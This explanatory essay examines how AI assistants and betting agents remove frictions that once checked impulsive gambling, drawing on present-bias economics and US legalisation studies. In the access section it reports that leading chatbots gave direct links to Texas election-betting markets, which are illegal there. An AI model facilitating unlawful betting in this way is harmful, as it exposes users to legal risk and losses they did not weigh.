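# What happens to people when an assistant removes the frictions that checked their impulses

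## What friction is, and how an assistant removes it

Friction is the time, effort, travel, attention or waiting it takes to get something, apart from its price. Queues, forms, drives across town and forgotten passwords are all friction. Economists, lawyers and software designers study friction, usually to get rid of it, and for most purposes that is sensible. But people also want things in the moment that they later wish they had gone without, and friction is the only thing that stops them from acting on some of those wants.

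AI assistants, programs that respond to requests in ordinary language, remove much of the nuisance from daily life. *Acceptability of AI Assistants for Privacy* (2025), a study of what experts and users think of software that manages privacy choices, describes assistants in general as products that "epitomize frictionless design". Some assistants, called AI agents, now also take actions for their users, such as buying something or transferring money.

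### One bet, placed three ways

Suppose someone has a feeling about tonight's football match and would like to put a few pounds on it.

The old way to bet is to go to a betting shop during opening hours, find the match on a printed coupon, mark a choice, queue if necessary, and hand the slip and the money to a clerk in view of anyone else in the shop. Many of the 19 British bettors whom Killick and Griffiths (2020) interviewed for *Why Do Individuals Engage in In-Play Sports Betting?* had started this way. One remembered a group going down in the lunch break to do the football coupon.

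By the time of the interviews, all 19 interviewees mainly used a smartphone. To start using a betting app, a customer has to open an account, prove who they are and deposit money. After that, there is no trip to the shop, no queue and no opening hours. One interviewee called betting by app "as quick as your thumb could move", and the American bookmaker FanDuel advertises its app with "Place bets lightning fast". There are also no other customers or staff around. A man who had sought treatment for his gambling told the interviewers for *How structural changes in online gambling are shaping the contemporary experiences* (2022), "No one's watching you, no one's judging you." The app user still has to find the right market among hundreds, compare odds, enter a stake and press the button.

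An AI agent takes over most of that. The trade outlet SBC News reported in *The conversational sportsbook has arrived* (July 2026) that Betcris, a bookmaker in Latin America, had begun taking bets by text or voice message in WhatsApp, through software called ChatBet. In one sample message, written in Spanish, a customer asks for a 200-peso combination bet on Mexico's match that includes a goal by the striker Santi Giménez. In another, the customer just asks for a recommendation for tonight, and so doesn't even have to choose the bet. The software builds the betting slip, requests a confirmation and places the bet.

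ChatBet's developers made betting faster by cutting steps. According to SBC News' *ChatBet* (2026), the first version was a menu in which the customer picked the fixture, the player and the market in turn, then confirmed. ChatBet's founder, Josh Swerdlow, thought this took far too long. The next version needed several messages, and the developers then worked to make that process as fast as possible. The company says the product doubled its clients' conversion rate (the share of people who go on to bet) and raised revenue per user by 22%. These figures are weak evidence because they come from the vendor, which doesn't describe the comparison behind them.

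| Cost | Betting shop | Phone app | Sentence to an AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | A trip to the shop | None | None |
| Waiting | Opening hours, perhaps a queue | Seconds | Seconds |
| Form-filling | A paper coupon each time | Sign-up once, then selection and stake | Sign-up once; the agent fills in the slip |
| Searching | Reading the coupon | Scrolling through markets | None; the bettor names the match |
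| Comparing | Walking to another shop | Switching apps or checking an odds site | The agent can recommend a bet, at one bookmaker's odds |
| Confirming | Handing over slip and cash | Pressing a button | Replying to a message |
| Being seen | Staff and other customers | Usually nobody | Usually nobody |

Confirmation is the last remaining step, and a few products have dropped it. *Sports Betting Goes Agentic* describes a service called Sire, whose agents react to events during a match and place bets automatically, faster than a person could. Its customers buy shares in the pooled results. The agents pay from a cryptocurrency wallet because banks and payment services gave AI agents only limited access. General-purpose chatbots have made betting easier too, but have not gone as far. Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI is showing Kalshi's World Cup odds inside ChatGPT* that users of ChatGPT, the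 most popular chatbot, could see the betting exchange's prices without leaving the conversation.

Removing a step, such as the trip to a betting venue, can also help the bettor. Some people interviewed for *How structural changes in online gambling are shaping the contemporary experiences* had more control at home than in venues, where they drank with friends, placed larger bets more often and chased their losses.

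### Access and ease

An impulsive want is one that is strong in the moment but that the same person, when calmer, would reject beforehand or regret afterwards. A bet that someone has planned all week is not impulsive, however fast they place it. Economists trace many impulsive wants to present bias, the extra weight people give to whatever happens now.

Removing friction can affect a want of this kind in two ways. The access effect is what changes when something forbidden or unavailable becomes available. The ease effect is what changes when something already available becomes quicker or simpler to get.

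Legalising online betting makes betting lawful and easier at the same time. People who would never have used an illegal bookmaker gain a lawful way to bet, and people who used to drive to a casino gain an app. Advertising tends to arrive too, so any later rise in losses is the combined result. An assistant usually arrives after the app is already legal and on the phone, and it reduces the little effort that remains. Using the whole effect of legalisation to forecast the effect of assistants would therefore probably overstate it, perhaps by a lot, and the size of the overestimate can't be worked out from the legalisation figures alone.

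For individuals, the line between the two effects blurs. Hing, Russell and colleagues (2022) interviewed 33 regular bettors aged 18 to 29 in New South Wales for *Smartphone betting on sports, esports and daily fantasy sports amongst young adults*. Many of them found betting venues unappealing and said they would not bet at all if they had to go to one. Venues had always been open to them, so the phone only made betting easier, yet it turned non-bettors into bettors. A change in ease can therefore have a large effect when the old obstacle kept people out altogether.

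Assistants also sometimes make things easier to access. *Do chatbots help Texans bet on elections?* (Prem and Kshirsagar, 2026) found that all the leading chatbots supplied direct links to markets for betting on the Texas Senate race, although betting on an election is a misdemeanour in Texas. A person who did not know such markets existed can discover and reach them in one step.

### A scale from automatic to impossible

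The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Levels of Friction* (2025), places every activity on a single scale according to how hard it is in practice:

- Level 0: automatic, the default, required or heavily subsidised.
- Level 1: legal, everywhere and advertised, with hardly any friction.
- Level 2: available and mostly safe to get, but annoying.
- Level 3: illegal or tricky, with some risk of legal trouble or lost status.
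- Level 4: illegal, and the authorities will try to stop or ruin anyone who does it, as with murder.
- Level 5: the whole world will mobilise against it, as with terrorism.
- Level 6: physically impossible, like a perpetual motion machine.

He claims that AI moves a great many activities down this scale at once, mostly from level 2 to level 1 or 0. Job applications are one of his examples. Applying used to be tedious enough that an employer could advertise a job and read the applications that came in. In software, AI-assisted applications now swamp public listings, and serious candidates have to find another way to reach employers. Similarly, if AI made filing lawsuits cheap, many more would be worth bringing, and courts that rely on the expense to limit their number might not cope. He expects that more capable AI could make activities at levels 3 to 5 easy as well.

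Mowshowitz's first principle is that less friction is better, and he would happily hand his own paperwork to an AI. But he worries about removing friction that is "load bearing", meaning that something else depends on it. His main case is sports betting. He thinks America was wrong to move it from level 2 to level 1, and without banning it, he would move it back by confining it to physical locations.

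The essay gives examples but no measurements, so it provides a vocabulary and a hypothesis. Its scale also combines legal barriers and effort into a single number, which cannot separate the changes in American sports betting's legal status and convenience that happened in the same few years. There is also little difference on the scale between betting by app and betting by message, since both are near level 1.

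One of his principles is that relative friction matters as well as absolute friction, because people drift towards whatever is easiest. Placing a bet in an app already takes seconds, so an assistant can remove little friction there. Applying for a state benefit may take an afternoon, and an assistant can remove nearly all of that work. If assistants make everything about equally easy, people will shift most towards the activities that used to be most tedious, many of which are good for them. Judging whether that outweighs the harm from easier impulses requires evidence that the scale doesn't provide.

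### Safeguards, accidents and sludge

Obstacles come about for different reasons, and the reason bears on whether anyone should miss them.

A safeguard is a friction that someone adds deliberately. In *Friction-in-Design Regulation as 21st Century Time, Place, and Manner Restriction*, the legal scholars Frischmann and Benesch (2023) use the speed bump as their model. Drivers slow down to avoid a jolt, which makes the street safer. They define friction as resistance that slows people down and so gives them a chance to think again. They want more of it online. For instance, a website that now accepts a contract at one click might impose a short delay or ask a question about the most important terms. Their framework for comparing such measures starts with the kind of burden the obstacle creates, how people behave when they meet it, and how the design produces that behaviour. They do not want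 speed bumps on every street, and they acknowledge that bumps can delay emergency vehicles. They can cite research linking speed bumps to fewer pedestrian injuries, but their case for friction in contracts still rests largely on argument.

Frischmann and Benesch mention in a footnote that a branch blown down in a storm may slow traffic as well as a speed bump, though nobody designed it. Much protective friction is similarly accidental. Surden (2007), in *Structural Rights in Privacy*, calls it a "latent structural constraint", meaning a cost that results from the state of technology and happens to limit some unwanted conduct. For example, the work of piecing together scattered records about a stranger long protected people's anonymity better than many laws did. Because nobody had enacted this constraint, nobody was monitoring it, and a new technology could remove it before lawmakers noticed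 that they had been relying on it. Surden adds that such constraints also block harmless acts, so when one fails, lawmakers can replace it with something more precise or decide that it was never worth having.

The walk to the betting shop fits this description well, except that Surden's constraints protect people from each other, whereas the walk protects bettors from themselves. Anyone who wants to replace the walk therefore has to answer the objection that adults may do as they like with their own money. *The case against efficiency* (Garland, Bak-Coleman and colleagues, 2026), a paper on social media, reserves "friction" for design choices that intentionally slow users, which excludes accidental frictions like the walk. That definition is too narrow here, since an assistant removes accidental frictions just as readily.

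Sludge is friction that keeps people from something they want on reflection, often to someone else's profit. The standard example is a subscription that takes one click to start and a phone call to cancel. Sunstein (2020), in *Sludge Audits*, describes it as "excessive or unjustified frictions", but definitions vary. Newall (2022), in *What is sludge?*, points out that in Sunstein's later book sludge can be good for people when it stops an impulsive act, which makes it hard to define a campaign against sludge. Shahab and Lades (2021), in *Sludge and transaction costs*, avoid this problem by counting only friction that gets in the way of beneficial actions. Newall would extend the word to any technique that leaves people worse off by their own standards. He cites gambling sites whose menus suggested monthly deposit limits of up to £100,000; when researchers replaced the menu with a blank box,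 customers set limits 40% lower on average. The menus did real harm but put no obstacle in anyone's way, so Shahab and Lades's narrower definition is more useful for a question about obstacles.

*Sludge, transaction benefits, and cognitive institutions* (Frolov, 2026) defines sludge as friction that people experience as excessive, so whether a step is sludge can depend on who faces it. For example, a day's delay on withdrawing savings protects one customer but infuriates another who has a bill to pay.

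An AI agent carrying out a request treats a pause before a bet, a search through hundreds of markets and an awkward cancellation form alike, as steps toward finishing the task. Unless its developers or its user tell it which ones matter, it will remove whatever it can. What it can remove depends partly on the seller. In the market simulation in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (2026), assistants helped customers by completing cancellations they would have fumbled, but requiring customers to cancel by phone wiped out almost all of that help. Companies have a strong reason to defend the frictions they profit from against agents, but nobody has the same reason to defend a friction like the walk to the betting shop.

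### How researchers separate cause from coincidence

Hing and colleagues also surveyed 267 young bettors every week for ten weeks and collected details of 1,378 betting sessions. Bettors who put a high value on privacy in a session reported more harm from it. Privacy may remove the social pressure that would have restrained them, or, as the researchers note, people who already bet harmfully may prefer to do it unseen. Quick access from home was associated with spending more than planned but, oddly, with less harm. Correlations like these cannot show what would happen if someone changed only the friction, but three research designs come closer.

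In a **randomised experiment**, researchers decide at random who faces the obstacle. A betting app might give a random half of its customers a ten-second pause before each bet. With enough customers, the two halves are alike in every other respect, so a difference in betting beyond what chance would produce must come from the pause. This is the clearest evidence available on how ease affects behaviour, but it covers only the people and the pause in the trial, usually for only a few weeks. It cannot show how bookmakers would respond if all of them had to add the pause, and a fall in betting does not by itself show that customers are better off.

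**Difference-in-differences** compares the change over time in places that changed a rule with the change in places that did not. In an invented example, bankruptcies rise from 10 to 14 per 10,000 people in states that legalise online betting, and from 9 to 11 in states that do not. The estimated effect is (14 − 10) − (11 − 9) = 2 per 10,000. Subtracting the second change removes the effect of whatever was happening everywhere, such as a recession. Researchers can use the method to study real laws, whole populations and several years. It assumes that, without the law, bankruptcies would have changed by the same amount in both groups of states. Researchers can make this plausible by checking earlier years, but can never prove it. The estimate also includes the effects of everything that the law brought with it, so it cannot separate access, ease and advertising.

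**Regression discontinuity** compares people just above and just below a cutoff that decides how they are treated. If a lender approves every applicant who scores 600 or more, applicants at 599 and 601 are nearly identical, except that only the second gets the loan. A difference in their later finances is good evidence of the loan's effect, provided that applicants cannot manipulate their scores to qualify and nothing else changes at 600. The comparison provides little evidence about applicants at 400 or 800. It also measures the effect of access, because the cutoff decides who gets a loan. To measure the effect of ease, researchers need a cutoff that changes only how long or how hard the process is, such as a five o'clock deadline after which approved borrowers wait until morning for the money.

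## Why a small obstacle can change a choice

A ten-second pause or a short form can stop a purchase that would do a lot of damage later. The obstacle only has to outweigh the purchase's appeal in the moment, which can be slight even when the later damage is great.

### The present-bias model

In the usual economic model, people discount the future at a steady rate. If next year counts for 5% less than this year, year eleven counts for 5% less than year ten, so the plan that looks best today still looks best when the time comes. But people often change their minds as the date gets near. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, imagine asking people in February to choose between seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. Virtually everyone would pick the seven hours. When 1 April arrives, most would rather wait and do eight.

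Economists describe this by multiplying everything that happens later by an extra factor, β (beta), which is below 1 for a present-biased person. At the moment of choice, the person maximises

U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

Here u₀ is the pleasure or pain of the present period, u₁ that of the next, and so on, while δ (delta) is the ordinary steady discount. With β = 1 this is the usual model. With β below 1, all future periods count for less relative to the present, but they keep their weights relative to each other. Suppose β = 0.6 and, for simplicity, δ = 1. In February the seven hours feel like 4.2 and the eight like 4.8, so the person plans on seven. On 1 April the seven count in full while the eight still feel like 4.8, so the person switches to the eight.

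### A bad purchase and a good application

A temptation good is something whose pleasure comes now and whose cost comes later. Suppose that buying something on credit gives a person 10 units of pleasure now and costs 14 later. An investment good is the opposite, with the effort now and the benefit later. Suppose that applying for a state benefit takes 5 units of effort now and brings 7 later. With β = 0.6 throughout, the person's choices come out like this:

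| Situation | Value in the moment | Choice | Long-run value of acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase, no obstacle | 10 − 0.6 × 14 = 1.6 | Buys | −4 |
| Purchase with a hassle of 2 | 1.6 − 2 = −0.4 | Does not buy | −6 |
| Purchase that arrives after a wait | 0.6 × (10 − 14) = −2.4 | Does not buy | −4 |
| Application, effort of 5 | 0.6 × 7 − 5 = −0.8 | Does not apply | +2 |
| Application, effort cut to 3 | 0.6 × 7 − 3 = +1.2 | Applies | +4 |

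The long-run value leaves out β and adds up the gains and losses. Measured this way, 2 units of hassle save the person from a loss of 4, and 2 units of help with the application lead them to accept a benefit worth 4 that they would otherwise have refused. An assistant that removes 2 units of effort from everything therefore harms this person at the checkout but helps them claim the benefit.

The hassle has to be immediate to stop the purchase. A fee of 2 on next month's bill would feel like only 1.2, so the purchase would still have a net value of +0.4 and the person would buy.

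A wait, unlike a hassle, puts both the pleasure and the cost in the future, so β shrinks them equally and the person judges the purchase as they would have in advance. If the craving were stronger, with 12 units of pleasure instead of 10, the hassle would no longer prevent the purchase (3.6 − 2 = 1.6), but the wait still would (0.6 × −2 = −1.2). A hassle can also prevent purchases that are worth making. If something gives 3 now and costs 2.5 later, its value in the moment is only 1.5, so a hassle of 2 would stop the person from buying it, but a wait would not.

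In theory, a wait perfectly separates good purchases from bad ones, but only under two conditions. First, the person must decide before the wait and receive the item after it. If customers are told to come back tomorrow and decide then, the temptation only moves to tomorrow, when the pleasure is immediate again. Second, the wait itself must do no harm, so the condition fails for someone with a burst pipe.

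The arrangement of steps matters as well as their number. In an example from *Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent* (Belova, Dementiev and colleagues, 2026), Bob is an engineer with β = 1/2 who would rather skip a tedious evaluation of his software. Alice, his team lead, blocks the shortcut he was going to take, but he plans a different one. She then adds a small task that takes 1 unit of effort and leads from the new shortcut back to the thorough route. When Bob gets there, the small task is the easiest thing to do next, so he takes it and ends up doing the full evaluation, for a total of 31 units of work instead of the 22 he first planned. Alice arranged this for her own purposes, and a shop could lead a customer towards a larger purchase in the same way. Belova and colleagues also prove that finding the fewest changes that will produce the desired behaviour is computationally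 intractable in general, even when the network of tasks is quite simple and the designer knows β exactly.

### Instant credit and slow savings

A wait stops protecting people from their impulses once someone offers a way around it. Laibson (1997) argued in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* that credit cards had removed this protection from Americans' savings.

The consumers in his model are present-biased and know it. They keep some of their wealth in cash and the rest in an asset that, like a house or a pension, takes time to sell or borrow against, in this case one period. The delay makes that asset a commitment device, a way for people to restrict their own later choices. Someone who feels like splurging today can spend only the cash. At the end of 1994, American households held over two-thirds of their $28.5 trillion in domestic assets in forms that are hard to turn into cash.

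Laibson then let his consumers borrow against the slow asset instantly. They could already borrow with a period's notice, so this is an ease effect with no access effect. The person choosing today can spend more now but can no longer stop future selves from doing the same. For most values of β, the loss outweighs the gain. At β = 0.6, the consumer would need a one-off payment worth 9% of a year's output to accept instant credit. The figure is 1.6% at β = 0.8, 29.5% at β = 0.4, and zero without present bias. (For β very close to zero the result reverses, because such a person is happiest spending nearly everything at once.) Laibson calculated these losses from the standpoint of the self who is choosing now, so even someone with present bias would turn down instant credit.

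The history loosely fits Laibson's model. In 1970, 16% of American families had a credit card that worked in more than one company's shops, and by 1989, 54% did. Personal saving averaged 7.3% of disposable income from 1946 to 1984 and 5.3% over the next ten years. But much else changed in the 1980s, and Laibson wrote only that financial innovation "may have caused" the decline. His model also leaves out emergencies, and he acknowledges that being able to spend in one might offset the losses.

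### When removing a hassle does net harm

People use the same checkout for things they need and things they will regret. Suppose that removing a hassle saves 2 on every sound purchase and adds a loss of 4 for every impulsive one, because the hassle would have stopped it. If a share p of all purchases is impulsive, the average gain from removing the hassle is

2(1 − p) − 4p = 2 − 6p

Removing the hassle has no net effect when p, the share of purchases that are impulsive, is one third. Above that share, removal does net harm. In general, the break-even share is the hassle divided by the sum of the hassle and the loss from an impulsive purchase. If that loss were 18 instead of 4, the break-even share would be one in ten.

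The calculation assumes that the hassle stops every impulsive purchase and no sound ones. If half of the impulsive buyers push through it, that half loses 2 to the hassle as well as the 4 from the purchase. Removing the hassle saves them the 2, so the break-even share rises to two thirds. If the hassle also deters some people with good reasons to buy, the case for removing it is even stronger.

The sum should also include investment goods, such as benefit applications. Suppose an assistant removes 2 units of hassle from each of 50 sound purchases, 30 impulsive ones and 20 benefit applications that people would otherwise have abandoned. People gain 100 units from the sound purchases, lose 120 from the impulsive ones and gain 80 from the applications, for a total of +60. Without the applications, the total would be −20. The result depends on what people use the assistant for, which can only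 be determined from data. Even when the total is positive, the gains and losses can be split very unevenly, for instance if a handful of people made all 30 impulsive purchases.

### Naive and sophisticated people

Whether people protect themselves depends on whether they expect to give in. O'Donoghue and Rabin call people sophisticated if they foresee their own present bias, and naive if they believe they will behave better next time. To illustrate the difference, O'Donoghue and Rabin describe a filmgoer whose β is 1/2 and a cinema that shows films worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 units of pleasure on four successive Saturdays.

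Suppose the filmgoer has to miss one film to write a report. Someone without present bias would write it on the first Saturday and miss the worst film. A naive person compares missing a film worth 3 today with missing one worth 5 next week, which feels like a loss of only 2.5, and puts the report off. The naive person does the same on the next two Saturdays and ends up missing the best film. A sophisticated person foresees the repeated delays and writes the report on the second Saturday.

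Now suppose there is no report, but the filmgoer has a coupon for only one film. The naive person skips the first two, expecting to hold out for the last, but gives in on the third Saturday because 13 next week, at half weight, is worth less than 8 today. The sophisticated person does worse. They know they would give in on the third Saturday, so on the second they would take the 5 rather than wait for an 8 that feels like 4. They foresee that choice as well, so they take the 3 on the first Saturday. Self-knowledge helps people get on with unpleasant work, but it can make temptation harder to resist, because holding out today seems pointless to someone who expects to give in tomorrow.

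This is why sophisticated people want commitment devices. On the first Saturday, the sophisticated filmgoer would gladly commit to seeing the film worth 8 or the one worth 13, while the naive filmgoer would see no reason to. O'Donoghue and Rabin think real people are a mixture of the two. Some join savings clubs that lock up their money until Christmas, and many smokers predict that they will have the willpower tomorrow that they lacked today.

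The people who most underestimate their weakness are the least likely to sign up for a spending limit, so low demand for one does not show that few people would benefit from it. An accidental obstacle like the walk to the betting shop protects these people anyway, because it requires no foresight.

A commitment device must also be hard to cancel in the moment of temptation, or it won't restrain its owner. Promises to other people often fail for this reason, since the person who made them can renegotiate later. Laibson adds that American courts will generally not enforce a penalty for breaking a promise to save, because the person who received the promise has lost nothing. People commit themselves with pensions and houses instead, partly because these are slow to turn into cash. Anything that speeds up selling or borrowing weakens that commitment, even unintentionally.

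### Rival explanations

In standard economic theory, friction can only make people worse off. Gul and Pesendorfer (2002), in *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice*, spell out the underlying assumption that adding options to a menu never makes the chooser worse off, since the chooser can ignore them. In 1988 Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy extended this reasoning to addiction. In their theory of rational addiction, as Gruber and Köszegi (2001) summarise it, people know that what they are taking is addictive and take it because the gains exceed the future costs. Such people would never make the purchase that gives 10 and costs 14. Everything they buy is worth buying, so a hassle of 2 just leaves them 2 worse off.

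Some evidence supports the theory of rational addiction. Smokers and drug users respond to prices, and some cut down today when they expect prices to rise later, which takes foresight. But *Addiction and Cue-Conditioned Cognitive Processes* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2002) lists behaviour that the theory cannot easily explain. Some alcoholics take disulfiram, a medicine that makes them ill if they drink, but a rational addict would have no reason to make a future option worse. Such an addict might enter a clinic to get away from what triggers cravings, but would prefer a clinic that kept heroin available in case the cravings came.

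Bernheim and Rangel explain these cases as attempts to prevent mistakes. In their model, a person is normally in a "cold" mode and weighs all the options and consequences. Cues associated with past use, such as a familiar street, can set off a "hot" mode in which the person takes the drug regardless of their preferences. This would explain why people so often fail to quit. In 2000, 70% of American smokers wanted to give up completely and 41% stopped for at least a day to try to quit, but only 4.7% managed more than three months. Soldiers who had become addicted to heroin or opium in Vietnam relapsed much less after coming home than other young male addicts did, and the model would explain this too, because home had fewer of the cues.

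This theory offers less support for adding small hassles. In the model, people in the hot mode ignore the price, so a tax burdens those who planned to buy without preventing unplanned purchases. A hassle that works like a price would have the same fault. Scarcity can help because it also blocks unplanned use, and it helps most when planners can stock up in advance. Bernheim and Rangel prefer a system in which anyone may buy, but buyers can irrevocably bar themselves from buying on chosen future dates, so people who want the drug on reflection lose nothing. The system fails if another seller is available, and it can work badly for people who cannot predict their moods. It also depends on users knowing their own weakness, one of the three premises adopted in the published version, *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2004). They admit that it is extreme to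 assume people in the hot mode ignore prices completely, and they suspect that a small tax would help if hot-mode users responded to it strongly enough.

The economist George Loewenstein had already distinguished hot states, such as hunger, anger and craving, from cold ones. In his models, people in a hot state misjudge the value of their options, whereas in Bernheim and Rangel's they overlook options or consequences altogether. Hungry shoppers buy more food, although they know that the hunger will pass. Loewenstein also assumes that people expect their future wants to resemble their present ones. Someone who is calm therefore underestimates the next craving and sees little need to prepare for it, so a compulsory delay is more useful than a voluntary limit. Loewenstein and two co-authors have analysed mandatory waiting periods for people who buy too many durable goods.

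Gul and Pesendorfer think that temptation does harm even to people who resist it. In the theory that Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, built from axioms about choices between menus, each option has a value on reflection, u, and a temptation value, v. The person picks whatever has the highest u + v. A menu is worth

highest (u + v) − highest v

Suppose not buying has u = 0 and v = 0, and buying has u = −4 and v = 3. Buying totals −1, which is less than 0, so the person resists. But the menu is worth 0 − 3 = −3, compared with 0 if buying were not an option. The loss of 3 comes from exercising self-control. If v for buying rises to 5, buying totals 1, so the person gives in and the menu is worth 1 − 5 = −4.

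On this theory, a count of purchases leaves out part of the harm from an easy checkout, so a break-even share based on that count is too high. Someone who opens a betting app, struggles and closes it without betting is still worse off for the struggle. A spending limit can also help someone who never reaches it, because it removes the larger temptations. In the present-bias model, such a limit has no value. Gul and Pesendorfer also use the theory to suggest why governments restrict casinos more than share trading. Casino bets tempt people because they pay out at once, whereas shares pay out later.

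Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, tested the theory's most distinctive prediction, that some people would rather remove a temptation even when they expect to resist it. In her laboratory experiment, the temptation was to read a story during a tedious task. She asked participants whether they wanted access to the story, then gave access to a random selection of those who had declined it, to see whether they would resist. A quarter to a third of participants fitted the prediction.

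| Theory | Effect of a delay | Demand for commitment devices | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard theory | Loses only purchases that were barely worthwhile | None | Only after bad luck or new information |
| Present bias | Stops purchases that are bad in the long run | From sophisticated people only | Before and after, but not at the time |
| Cue-triggered mistakes | Helps if the hot mode passes first | From people who know their cues | Possible even during the act |
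| Hot and cold states | Helps if it outlasts the state | Weak, since calm people underestimate cravings | Once the state has passed |
| Costly temptation | Weakens the temptation by postponing the pleasure | Even from people who would resist | About having faced the temptation |

Every theory in the table is compatible with a fall in purchases after a delay is introduced, so a fall alone doesn't distinguish between them. The length of the delay is more informative. Under present bias, a delay works if it moves the pleasure outside what the person treats as "now", even if that period is very brief. If a craving is the cause, a ten-second delay may have no effect, while a night's sleep may have a large one. A person's willingness to pay for a restriction is evidence against standard theory, but unwillingness is not evidence for it, because naive people are also unwilling to pay.

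### Whose judgement counts

Calling the purchase a loss of 4 favours the long-run view over that of the person at the checkout, who values it at +1.6. O'Donoghue and Rabin concede that such comparisons are "in principle problematic", but they adopt the long-run view, which they define as the judgement of an imaginary earlier self who has nothing to decide and weighs every later period equally. Some economists have proposed counting a change as an improvement only if the person would accept it at every point in time. O'Donoghue and Rabin find this too strict, because what a person wants on one evening could then rule out a change they want on every other day.

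Gul and Pesendorfer object to the long-run view. Their example is Gruber and Köszegi's calculation that high cigarette taxes would make smokers better off. They argue that smokers might vote against those taxes on any day of their smoking lives, and that the earlier self who would have approved is "long dead". They accept a restriction as an improvement only if the person would choose it. This standard can still allow a restriction that people would reject in the middle of a temptation, because they may well choose it beforehand. The objection is strongest against restrictions that the person was never asked about.

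In Bernheim and Rangel's account, a person has only one set of preferences, and choices made in the hot mode are errors. This fits an addict who knows, while using, that using is a disaster. It is less helpful for an ordinary shopper, because somebody has to decide which of the shopper's choices were errors. The account also implies that a drug like soma in *Brave New World*, which keeps its users blissful whatever their circumstances, would count as an improvement, and Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that this is controversial.

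Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, question whether people have a settled preference that their earlier or later self could be right about. They argue that people have immediate wants, practical goals, identities and values at once, and that the tools they use, including AI systems, change all of these over time. If so, an assistant that makes betting effortless may alter how much its user wants to bet, and the user's earlier and later judgements are no longer independent of the assistant.

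Deciding in advance still has an advantage, because no pleasure is within reach to distort the person's judgement. But the person may not yet know something important. Someone who resolved in January not to spend money on travel may learn in May that a parent is ill. Hindsight can be biased too, because even a sound purchase can look foolish when the pleasure is over and the bill is due. Either judgement alone is therefore weak evidence that a want was impulsive. The evidence is much stronger when a person rejected the purchase beforehand and also regrets it afterwards.

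## Natural experiments: the legalisation of online gambling

From 1992 to 2018, American federal law confined almost all legal sports betting to Nevada. New Jersey's voters approved sports betting in 2011, and the state spent years defending it in court. In May 2018 the Supreme Court sided with New Jersey in *Murphy v. NCAA*, ruling that the federal ban intruded on powers the Constitution leaves to the states. Delaware and New Jersey opened betting counters within a month, and in August the bookmaker DraftKings took the first online bet outside Nevada. By the end of 2025, 39 states and the District of Columbia allowed some form of sports betting, and Americans legally bet a record $167 billion that year, according to *Podcast advertising by online sports betting platforms and alcohol brands, 2024-2025*.

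US states legalised online betting at different times. Betting apps launched in Pennsylvania in May 2019, in Michigan in January 2021 and in New York in January 2022, while California had none by 2025. Much of the timing depended on court cases and legislative calendars, so researchers can use difference-in-differences to compare each newly legal state with states that had not yet legalised. States that legalised early make poor comparisons for later ones, because if harm is still growing in the early states, comparing the two would understate the harm in the later ones. Most recent studies use methods that avoid such comparisons.

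Many states also allowed betting at counters in casinos and racetracks before they allowed it on apps. That gap helps researchers separate the effect of making betting legal from the effect of making it easy.

### How much more people bet

After a state allowed betting by phone, deposits with online bookmakers in a typical county rose about tenfold. Goss and Mangrum (2026) calculated this in *Sports Betting Across Borders*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report, using transactions from over 80 million bank and card accounts between 2018 and 2025. Average deposits rose by $46 per person per quarter, from $2.50, and were still climbing three years after launch. The share of people who made a deposit in a given quarter rose by 3.1 percentage points, from 0.6%. Deposits are not the same as losses, because bettors can withdraw their winnings. But bookmakers keep a cut, so bettors as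 a group lose more when they bet more.

Most of the lasting increase in gambling spending after states launched online betting came from returning users. In *Online Market Launch and the Distribution of Gambling Risk*, McCarthy, Taylor and Wilbur (2024, revised April 2026) followed 1.2 million people in 23 states. They compared each state that launched online betting with a weighted mix of states without it, where gambling had followed the same path before the launch. Spending rose by $3.64 per person per month. New users accounted for about a fifth of the rise in participation but less than 12% of the rise in spending, and their contribution faded within months.

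McCarthy and colleagues also measured how often people spent more than 1% of their income on gambling over three months. The launch of online gambling raised that rate by 0.78 percentage points. About 42% of the rise came from people who crossed the threshold in consecutive three-month periods. This repeated overspending kept growing, mostly among people with lower incomes and people who gambled before the launch. Existing gamblers already had a way to gamble, so their extra spending looks more like an effect of ease than of access. But the data cover only legal online channels, so someone who switched from an illegal bookmaker to a legal app would also appear to be spending more.

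### Betting counters and betting apps

Credit records provide the clearest contrast between access and ease. Hollenbeck, Larsen and Proserpio (2024), in *The Financial Consequences of Legalized Sports Gambling*, analysed the files of 4.4 million Americans from March 2016 to June 2023, drawn from a representative sample of roughly 7 million. The researchers could test whether a state's whole population got into more financial trouble after its law changed, but the files do not show who bets.

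The journal *Management Science* has since accepted a revised version of *The Financial Consequences of Legalized Sports Gambling*, which separates the effect of legalising betting from the effect of adding online betting. Legal betting of any kind lowered the average credit score by 0.7 points, on a scale from 300 to 850. Adding online betting in states that already had in-person betting lowered it by about 12 points. People in those states could already bet legally, so online betting mostly made it easier. Taken at face value, the estimates suggest that making betting easier harmed people's credit far more than making it legal.

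But the 12-point figure is much larger than those in earlier versions. The abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Financial Consequences of Legalized Sports Gambling* (July 2024) gave a fall of roughly 0.3% after any legalisation. Hollenbeck's presentation to the Minnesota Senate, *The Financial Consequences of Legal Sports Gambling* (2025), equates 1% with 7 points, so 0.3% is about 2 points. In the October 2024 draft, scores took four years to fall that far, and the average effect over the whole period was smaller. *Gambling, Sports Betting, and Prediction Markets*, an online textbook chapter, gives the figures from an April 2025 draft, and UCLA Anderson Review's *As States Permitted Online Sports Gambling, Citizens' Personal Financial Health Suffered* summarises another draft. The source for bankruptcies in the latest version is Daily Citizen's *Online Sports Betting Significantly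 Worsens Financial Health, Study Suggests*, from a Christian advocacy group that opposes gambling.

| Version | Any legal betting | Online betting | Bankruptcy filings with online betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 draft | −0.12% (about −0.9 points) | −0.39% (about −2.8 points) | Up 25–30% after three to four years |
| April 2025 draft | −0.8 points | −2.75 points | Up about 10% |
| Draft in UCLA Anderson Review | Very small or none for counters alone | About −2% (about −14 points) | Up 25–30% |
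| Published version | −0.7 points | About −12 points | Up about 25% |

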